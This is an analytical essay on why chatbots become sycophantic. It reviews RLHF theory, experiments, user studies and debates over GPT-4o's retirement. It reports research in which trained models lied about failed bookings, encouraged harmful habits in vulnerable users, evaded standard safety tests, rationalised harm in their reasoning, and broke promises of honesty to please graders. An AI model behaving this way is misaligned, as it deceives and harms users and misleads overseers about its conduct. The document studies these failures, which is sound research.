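If a model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user thinks, training has little agreement with the user to amplify. This suggests that training is more likely to make a model agreeable when it gives advice than when it does arithmetic, since a base model can easily produce both a warm and a critical reply to the same business plan.

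The average reward for each kind of reply doesn't always determine whether training makes agreement more common. Suppose that every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which explain the mistake unusually well, score 3. The average correction scores only 0.15, so weak training favours agreement, which rises from 40% to 48% of replies at β = 1. But at β = 2 it falls to 19%, because stronger training concentrates on the few excellent corrections. A few very high-scoring flattering replies could have the opposite effect. As training gets stronger, the best-scoring replies come to matter more than the typical ones.

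Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for the simpler method that Chai used, which shows the user only the highest-scoring draft. If 40% of drafts agreed with the user and these always outscored corrections, choosing from four drafts would raise agreement to 87%, since the user would see a correction only when all four drafts were corrections.

### From raters' choices to the reward

The reward gap of 0.5 in the example corresponds to a mild preference. Reward models are usually based on the assumption that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between the answers' scores. A gap of 0.5 then means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. This preference is enough to produce a model that agrees 83% of the time if training optimizes strongly for reward.

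Shapira and colleagues also show how raters' preference for agreement affects the learned reward. With unlimited data and a reward model of the right form, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are above zero. Log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided results, so a simple count of wins can mislead. If 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction.

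The bias favours whatever opinion the user holds. Collecting opinions from both sides of a debate does not remove it, because raters who favour supportive answers can reward agreement with either side. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they still hold any misconceptions they wrote into them. ChatGPT users give this kind of rating when they click thumbs-up.

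It does test whether real reward models favour agreement. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had another model draft answers and picked the highest-scoring draft. As they increased the number of drafts, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

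On most of the prompts, the reward models scored truthful answers higher. The researchers also used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, so some of the gap in scores may be due to an encouraging tone. The reward models were small and public, whereas companies use larger, private ones. The questions also had right answers, unlike most requests for an opinion on a business plan. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence of how much flattery it causes in commercial chatbots. The researchers also derived from their theorems a penalty on agreement that would stop the growth, but they did not test it.

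### Training on simulated users

Agreement is a fairly mild thing for a model to learn from people's approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, set out to see how much worse it could get. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Because experimenting on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical, they had language models play the users and score the replies. In each round the chatbot held many conversations, and training then made the replies from the best-scored conversations more likely and those from the worst-scored ones less likely. The researchers built four settings:

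| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | An apparently successful booking; the user could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | A pleasant experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
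| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

The original model almost always behaved well in most of the settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the original model's size, also behaved much worse after the same training.

In the first version of the therapy setting, every simulated user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made most users reward sound advice instead. Only a minority, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage this minority and give everyone else sound advice, even when the minority was only 2% of users. It did the same when the profiles didn't mention gullibility.

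The amplification formula helps explain why 2% is enough. It reweights the answers to each prompt separately, so good feedback from the other 98% doesn't protect people whose messages look different. The vulnerable users only need to be recognisable and common enough to appear in training.

The damage does not show up in averages, and a company tracking average satisfaction would have seen satisfaction improve. Training barely changed the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and did not change them at all when 2% of users were vulnerable.

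The researchers also let a therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's history. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for a conclusion one already favours. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later found the same pattern in all five of their settings when instructions contradicted what training had rewarded. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained a model to follow a set of rules and then rewarded it for breaking them. The earlier training sometimes slowed the change but did not prevent it, and the models often reasoned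 that their rules did not apply.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little, even when they made up 75% of the data, and it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, which made them look safer than they were. Having a second model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them often helped, but none of the four versions of this method was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot could still learn openly harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to notice.

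These experiments show what training does with feedback that rewards harm, but they can't show how common such feedback is, because the researchers designed it. The researchers themselves call the advice setting unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two replies long, and the models were small even by 2024 standards. Meta's trial used real users and balanced hearts against helpfulness and safety. The resulting chatbot was more cheerful and had a habit of saying goodbye. This outcome was much milder than in the experiments, though Meta's safety scores also fell a little, and its researchers did not look for a vulnerable 2% of users.

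### Sycophancy inside the model

A disposition acquired in training should leave traces inside the network. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations when the model flatters and when it doesn't, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can then add this direction to the model's activations or subtract it, which is called steering. If adding it makes the model flatter more and subtracting it makes the model flatter less, the direction plays some part in causing the flattery.

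In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions of this kind for character traits. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) says the method automates the subtraction and uses the result to monitor and adjust traits such as sycophancy. Researchers have to describe sycophancy before they can extract a vector for it, and *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes it as putting user satisfaction first "by emphasizing praise and agreement".

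That description combines two behaviours that Vennemeyer and colleagues separated. They used simple questions that the models answered correctly when nobody offered an opinion, and varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. From this they found a direction for agreeing with a false claim, one for agreeing with a true claim, and one for praising the user. In the early layers, the two agreement directions were almost the same, with a similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed separate from both throughout.

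Steering confirmed the separation. In one model, adding the direction for false agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by about 17 percentage points, averaged over the layers, while the other two behaviours changed by about one point at most. So when a model tells a user that she is right, its activations can differ depending on whether she is, even though the words are the same. This kind of sycophancy is hard to explain as ignorance. The paper leaves open whether it counts as dishonesty.

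The separation was weaker on harder questions, and the evidence on praise comes mostly from constructed examples. The separation also makes flattery harder to correct with a single adjustment, because a chatbot that stops endorsing the claim about one in five visitors might still call the woman's plan brilliant. Vennemeyer and colleagues think broad sycophancy vectors still work because they overlap with several behaviours.

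A model's character also seems to affect how sycophantic it is, though the effect varies between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, which the researchers had extracted without any examples of sycophancy. On Qwen, selected roles achieved 98% of the reduction in measured sycophancy that a purpose-built vector did, and on Gemma they achieved 68%. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models more and less agreeable personas. The more agreeable personas were much more sycophantic in some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect was notably weaker in others, such as GPT-OSS 20B. In some models, then, flattery may come with a pleasant character that developers gave the chatbot for good reasons.

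None of this work shows where a model's sycophancy came from. Pretraining text contains plenty of human flattery, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from that text and how much from later training. Measuring the same directions before and after RLHF would help show how much each stage contributes.

### Whether a disposition is an interest

A salesman gains something when the customer buys, but what a model gains from a thumbs-up is less obvious. The click changes nothing in the model at the time and affects the weights only if the company later trains on it. "The model's interest" can mean at least three things, which need different evidence.

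On the most literal reading, the model represents approval as a goal. It internally estimates what will please the user or the grader (the process that scores its answers) and chooses its answer based on that estimate. If so, changing the estimate should change the answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader favored one thing and OpenAI's leadership favored another, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their behavior.

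The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that targeted ability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the work by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers. The change between versions was much smaller when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, so the models had not simply become more suggestible.

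This is strong evidence that a model can come to act on beliefs about what earns reward. But it comes from coding and honesty tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might think about graders in tasks that resemble its training but fall back on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat. Someone could adapt the test to flattery by teaching one copy of the model that raters reward blunt criticism and another that they reward praise, then giving both the snack-box plan. The model would be tracking approval if only the second copy gushed, and following a habit if both did.

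A weaker reading is that the model only behaves as if approval were its goal. People say in this sense that a plant wants light because it bends around an obstacle to reach it, without supposing that the plant has a picture of the sun. Evidence for this reading would be that, after training, the model changes its tactics when the old ones stop working, for example by switching to gruff-sounding agreement when a user objects to compliments. The model would also have to show no sign of acting on beliefs about approval, which is hard to establish because a test can miss them.

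When the researchers blocked the booking assistant's lies, it found another way to avoid bad feedback. But this switch happened during training, so the training process behaved as if it were after approval. The finished model didn't notice an obstacle and work around it. The targeting of vulnerable users is a better example of a model acting as if it were after approval, because a single finished model treated different people differently. Yet two fixed habits, each triggered by its own cue, would produce the same result.

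On the third reading, reward made certain ways of answering more common during training, and the model still answers in those ways whether or not they earn approval now. It should therefore sometimes use them where they don't. Meta's chatbot is the clearest example. Saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello is a poor way to earn a heart, but it resembles messages that did earn one. The separate directions for agreement and praise also fit this reading, because a single wish for approval might be expected to drive both together. However, a model with such a wish could also act on it through separate mechanisms.

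Habit is probably the best current explanation for everyday flattery. The evidence that models pursue reward as a goal is stronger in tasks with an obvious grader, though this explanation may become more relevant to chat. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 acted on beliefs about the grader more as its training went on. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tasks for reward. Its behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The same model could act out of habit in conversation and pursue reward when writing code.

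Which reading is right affects what a user can do about the bias. Someone with enough experience of the chatbot could learn to discount a habit because it is constant, but a model that pursues approval could exaggerate more or less depending on what it estimates each user wants to hear. If the habit reading is right, "interest" is only shorthand for a consistent bias, but the woman who invests her savings because of that bias is no better off than if the model were pursuing approval.

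### Who supplied the bias and who chose the reward

One objection is that a chatbot's flattery reflects people's own preferences and the model adds nothing of its own. Shapira and colleagues accept that optimisation amplifies an existing bias in the reward, and they trace that bias to the people who compared the answers.

For plain agreement, this is largely right about the direction of the bias but less convincing about its size. In the worked example, raters chose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, and the strength of training raised the chatbot's rate of agreement to 83%. Sometimes the raters weren't even the source of the behaviour. The simulated travellers gave good marks when they seemed to have the tickets they wanted, which is different from wanting to be lied to about a booking. Meta's users put hearts on friendly farewells at the end of a conversation, but they weren't asking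 for farewells at the beginning.

The other objection is that the model's disposition is a by-product of the company's interest, because the company chose the reward. It also chose how hard to train and whose ratings to count, and it can test the result before release. Meta's choice of reward had a commercial side. Han and colleagues picked hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Each ten-point rise in the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. The researchers regarded this as a sign of satisfaction, but it also made approval a convenient stand-in for return visits.

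The company's motive explains why the training happened, but not why it produced the behaviour it did. Meta wanted satisfied users who came back, but giving heart reactions the heaviest weight in training produced a less helpful chatbot that closed conversations early. Academic researchers with no product to sell got flattery and worse from the same kind of reward. A company is still responsible for a disposition that it discovers before launch and releases anyway, as OpenAI's own staff say happened with HH. But the disposition can outlast the motive. If Meta stopped caring about return visits, a model it had already trained on heart reactions would still close conversations early.

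## The user's interest: what people want in the moment

Chatbots learned to agree with people from the choices of human raters, who often preferred agreement. Flattery can therefore be explained by the user's interest alone. People enjoy validation, ask for it and come back for more, and a chatbot that supplies it serves them much as a bartender serves someone who orders a second drink. The woman with the snack boxes could have asked the chatbot to find flaws in her plan, but she just pasted it in, got praise and said yes to the pitch.

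### People ask for agreement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation could leave a user holding false beliefs, making moral judgments that are not really her own, or acting in ways that do not fit her values. To protect users' privacy, language models read and graded the conversations. On a four-step scale, their grades were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time.

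Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

In most of the flagged conversations about beliefs, the user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. Claude rarely invented things outright. In the flagged conversations about right and wrong, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few argued with the answer.

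Users also approved of such conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was above average even when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It fell well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, because many of them already regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then told Claude "it wasn't me".

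Only some users rate their conversations, and those who do rate the whole conversation with one click. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, because they never saw one.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often, on average, than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

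The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an endorsing or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, those who had talked to the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62% and 28%.

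People nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so these gaps combine the effects of praise and criticism. Cheng and colleagues had found that people tend to read a neutral reply as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants who felt vindicated may have been in the right. But the preference for endorsement appeared in all three experiments, without participants being trained to have it.

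Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which weakens the idea that they simply chose comfort. They thought they had received a real judgment of their behaviour that happened to be favourable. A high rating for a flattering reply doesn't show whether the rater wanted good news only if it was true, or wanted it even if it was made up.

### A platform that wants only the user's good

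Even a company that cares only about its users has to infer what they want mostly from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how such a company can harm the people it means to help. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have wanted someone to take the bowl away.

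Their model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of her, and if the item appeals, she goes on to the next without deciding to. The forward-looking self weighs up the whole visit, including the time that the impulsive self will waste, and decides whether to come at all. The model was meant for feeds of posts and videos, but a chatbot's replies can serve as the items. Four quantities describe them:

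| Quantity | Meaning | In the business-plan case |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to the forward-looking self while she still wants more | How much a reply helps with the plan |
| W | Value of what she could be doing instead | Sleep |
| q ("span") | Chance, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants another | How many replies the plan really needs |
| p ("moreishness") | Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | How hard it is to turn down the offer of a pitch |

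A visit has two phases. In the first, the forward-looking self still wants more. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W to her. Then she is done, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and loses the time. So:

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

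net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit is below zero, the forward-looking self stays away. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the first phase always lasts five items and brings a benefit of 2.5. Only the second phase changes with p:

| p | Expected items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | −1.5 if she came |

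As the company makes its replies more moreish, visits get longer and look more successful, but the user benefits less and less from them. She breaks even when p, which measures how moreish the replies are, is about 0.714. Just beyond that point she quits, and the company, which has seen its numbers rise until then, doesn't know why. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value of p that makes visits longest always leaves the user with zero net benefit.

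A more useful product can produce the same engagement figures. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises from 0.8 to about 0.84, visits also last 7.3 items, but the net benefit is about 2.17, or 13 times as much. The company can't tell from session length alone which kind of improvement it has made.

Visits can also lengthen when the same help takes more items to deliver. With no moreishness, v = 1.2 and q = 0.9 give ten items and a benefit of 2, compared with five items and a benefit of 2.5 before. A chatbot that spread its costings over six replies would have this effect.

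Some moreishness can be good for the user if it comes with value. For example, a warm tone might keep her reading and also make criticism easier to take. If v equals 1.5 + p in the example, her benefit rises from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0 at p = 0.55. A company that maximised length would raise p to 0.87, where her benefit falls to zero.

Unlike someone scrolling a feed, a chatbot user has to type something to get the next reply. This pause helps her consider whether continuing is good for her in the long run. The pause is shorter when the chatbot makes an offer that needs only a "yes".

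They also differ in a way that hurts her. In the model, the user can estimate what a visit is worth to her on average, and she eventually quits because of that estimate. Flattery distorts it. Suppose that p is 0.8 and the praise makes her think replies are worth 2 each when they are worth 1.5. She keeps coming back because she expects to gain 1 from each visit, but she loses 1.5 each time. The participants who called an endorsing chatbot objective seem likely to make this mistake.

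The model therefore only partly supports the claim that flattery needs no outside interest. It shows that a company can do harm without greed, and that giving people what they choose can be bad for them. So a company can't defend a reply just by pointing out that the user chose it.

### Wanting more and liking less

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's preferences don't change, but over several weeks people can come to enjoy something less while wanting it more. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction one can change without the other.

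Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots. They steered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and showed personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Each participant talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about politics.

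On the first day, people found the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than at first and partly because they found the colder ones more so. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. People liked moderate warmth best and were put off by the most effusive version.

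Wanting went the other way. The researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and the answers rose over the month, faster for those with a relationship-seeking version. Taking each person's liking and wanting together, they sorted participants into four groups:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

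The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less include users of all five versions, even the cold ones, so warmth can't account for all of them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person joins this group for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal rather than political. These effects are moderate, but they would add up across hundreds of millions of users. The largest group came to both like and want the chatbot more, and for them, what they wanted in the moment may have been a good guide to their interests.

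In one trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot did not measurably improve people's emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who talked about personal matters were very slightly worse off emotionally than those who talked about politics. Participants followed a set timetable, so the trial measured sadness and stated intentions rather than whether people would have come back by choice. It does show that first-session ratings overstate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later, and most ratings used in training come from single conversations.

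### The case for letting adults choose

People who opposed GPT-4o's retirement made a forceful argument from autonomy. When OpenAI brought it back in August 2025, Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much the model's qualities mattered to people, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. OpenAI retired the model for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from the eight months around these events.

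Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. Many objected most to losing the choice. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes a child's plate away and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

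That complaint rests on a serious argument. Adults often spend evenings on comfort, and nobody asks a novelist or an old friend to prove that the evening was good for them. A user knows his own life better than a company that knows only averages. If the company makes the chatbot less warm for his own good, it overrides his judgment on a question that is his to settle. OpenAI accepts this principle. When it announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it promised a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults" (OpenAI, 2026).

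Some defenders also pointed to specific benefits. Lai quotes a creative professional who called the model a partner in the business and its loss a huge blow. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought that socially ostracised or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot or using it as a journal.

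The campaign to keep GPT-4o was also still going in October 2026, eight months after the model's retirement. By then 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep it, and supporters were asking OpenAI at least to preserve its weights, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). In late February more than thirty people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. People who still want something after eight months of thinking and arguing about it probably want it on reflection, not just in the moment.

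*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the newer models could do. But protesters could grieve and still have good reasons to object, and those who relied on GPT-4o for work had an ordinary customer's complaint. The protesters were also self-selected, which is a stronger reason for caution. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and someone harmed by GPT-4o would be unlikely to campaign for it. By the time of the retirement, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

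OpenAI's evidence about what users wanted was also weak. It cited the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day, but ITHome reports that a second petition objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months. OpenAI had made GPT-4o hard to choose and then took the low figure as evidence of what users preferred, an inference that Kleinberg and colleagues warn against.

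The autonomy argument is strongest when people know what they are choosing. Most of GPT-4o's defenders knew it was warm and wanted it for that reason. But if the woman with the snack boxes takes "well thought through" as a real assessment, she thinks the chatbot looked for faults and found none, so she can hardly have chosen comfort over criticism.

### Which self has authority

Whether flattery serves the user depends on which of the user's wishes count. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the forward-looking self as the person's "actual" ones. This is an assumption of their model, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether it can be justified.

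Harry Frankfurt offered one justification in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt argued that the desire the addict endorses is more truly his, and that when he takes the drug anyway, he does not act of his own free will. A willing addict has the same craving but is happy to have it.

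Applied to chatbots, this test sometimes favours users' long-term interests and sometimes what they want in the moment. The woman wanted praise at midnight, but she probably wouldn't want to decide what happens to her savings on the basis of praise. But many of GPT-4o's defenders wanted its warmth and were glad that they wanted it, so by Frankfurt's standard their wish was fully their own.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and has no special authority over the first. It may even be less authentic than the first. A man who enjoys talking to a chatbot in the evening may wish he didn't, only because he has seen people mock it online. Watson thought a person's values, meaning what she judges worth wanting, were a better guide. Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish deep guiding values from shallow preferences. They add that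 each person has to discover her own values, so a chatbot that overrode a user's wishes in the name of better ones could also disempower her.

Economists have tried to judge welfare without deciding which self is the real one. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel still use choice as the guide to welfare, but they count one option as clearly better for a person than another only if she never picks the second when the first is available. If she picks praise at midnight and criticism at breakfast, her choices alone don't show which is better for her. An analyst may disregard one of those choices only with independent evidence that something went wrong with it, for instance that she misunderstood what she was choosing.

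By this standard, information matters rather than timing. The woman's choice at breakfast deserves more respect than her choice at midnight if by then she has found out about the delivery costs or realised that the chatbot praises most plans. If she merely feels gloomier in the morning, it deserves no more respect.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden are more sceptical. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they criticise economists for assuming that every person has an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences are merely hidden by psychological error. People may have no such preferences. The forward-looking self would then be only a mathematical convenience, and a company that claimed to serve it would be acting on its own idea of what a sensible customer wants.

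That criticism is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know a user's deeper wishes, but it does little to weaken the argument about information. We don't need to believe in an inner rational agent to think that someone deciding about her savings would want to hear about a missing cost. Her later judgment isn't better just because it comes later, either. If the snack boxes had sold, she might have thanked the chatbot for its encouragement, but the reply would have been just as careless. The test is whether she would accept the way she was advised if she had the information the chatbot had or could easily have pointed out. A sympathetic reply passes that test when someone asks for sympathy after a bad day and knows that is what he is getting.

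### Wishes that the product helped to make

A chatbot that people use every day may be partly responsible for their wishes, which this section has so far taken as given. If so, satisfying those wishes is weaker evidence that the chatbot serves its users. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith applied this reasoning to consumer goods, arguing that a producer that creates a want can't justify its product by how urgently people want it.

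Friedrich Hayek argued in 1961 that almost all wants beyond the most basic come from other people. Nobody is born wanting novels, and a taste for them is no less valuable because novelists helped to create it. Hayek was surely right that the origin of a want doesn't discredit it. The objection to flattering chatbots therefore needs further support, such as evidence that users come to want the flattery more without enjoying it more.

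Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to use either a relationship-seeking chatbot or a cold one for a month. The relationship-seeking version made people about 6 points keener, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future than the cold one did. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the type of chatbot made no detectable difference to their intentions a month later, so repeated use seems necessary to build the demand. The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions declined over the same weeks, whereas readers who come to love novels generally enjoy them more as they go on.

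Users may also come to see the chatbot as more like a friend. Participants still thought of it as more of a tool, but those with a relationship-seeking version placed it about 14 points closer to "friend" on the scale. That could affect how they take its advice, since people expect a friend to be on their side.

GPT-4o's case is harder to interpret. By Wu's count, it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. Its defenders formed their preferences while using the model OpenAI had chosen for them, and at least some of their loyalty probably came from familiarity. But hundreds of millions of other people used the same default and gave it up without protest, so exposure alone doesn't produce such loyalty.

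Users also bring some wish for validation to these products. A third of the British participants had already turned to AI for company or emotional support in the year before the trial, mostly to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the endorsing reply after reading it once. The evidence fits the view that chatbots strengthen an existing taste, by a few points a month in the one long trial. A new user's own wish for validation can explain most of the appeal of a flattering answer, but it explains less after a year of daily use, because the company's choices and the model's habits have by then helped shape that wish.

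## Whether the three explanations compete, and how to test them

The three explanations can all be true of the same reply. Users approve of flattering answers, and training on their approval gives the model a disposition to flatter. Flattery brings users back, and the company releases the version they return to most, so it can release a flattering model without anyone wanting users to be flattered.

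Some links in this chain have better evidence than others. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed them, and Shapira and colleagues proved under what conditions training amplifies such a preference. OpenAI released HH, a version that users had come back to more often. The middle link is the weakest, because little public evidence ties flattery itself to return visits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. But this finding concerns conversation length rather than return visits, and someone already absorbed in a chatbot is likely both to exchange such messages and to keep talking.

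### Immediate causes and selection

Biologists often have several correct answers to one question, and one doesn't replace another. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire had started flying south on a particular night in August. The immediate cause was shorter days and the arrival of cold air. There was also an evolutionary cause. Warblers eat insects and would have starved if they stayed north for the winter, so natural selection preserved the habit of leaving.

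The immediate cause of a flattering reply is the disposition in the model's weights. The company's choice between versions of the model acts like natural selection. Users' liking for praise is the environment that lets flattery succeed, just as the lack of insects in winter lets migration succeed for birds that eat them.

The comparison with natural selection is limited because natural selection has no foresight, whereas OpenAI's staff could talk to HH, dislike it and hold it back. Natural selection also works over thousands of generations, while OpenAI was choosing from a handful of candidates. Its choice could preserve flattery that training had already produced, but probably couldn't add much.

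Selection can also favour a trait by accident. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) describes a toy that sorts balls by size, letting the smaller ones fall through holes. Only green balls reach the bottom, because the smallest balls happen to be green. Flattery could have been selected in the same way. If people came back to HH because it wrote better emails, OpenAI selected a flattering model without selecting it for its flattery.

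When causes work together like this, nobody can divide the blame into percentages. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 57% of its replies. The figure would be 42% if its training had not used ratings, and 50% if the company had not chosen between versions by how often users returned. If users didn't enjoy flattery, neither step would favour it, and the figure would be 35%. Ratings then account for 15 points, the choice of version for 7, and users' tastes for 22, but those 22 are the same points already counted under ratings and the choice of version.

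### Training models to win customers, votes and clicks

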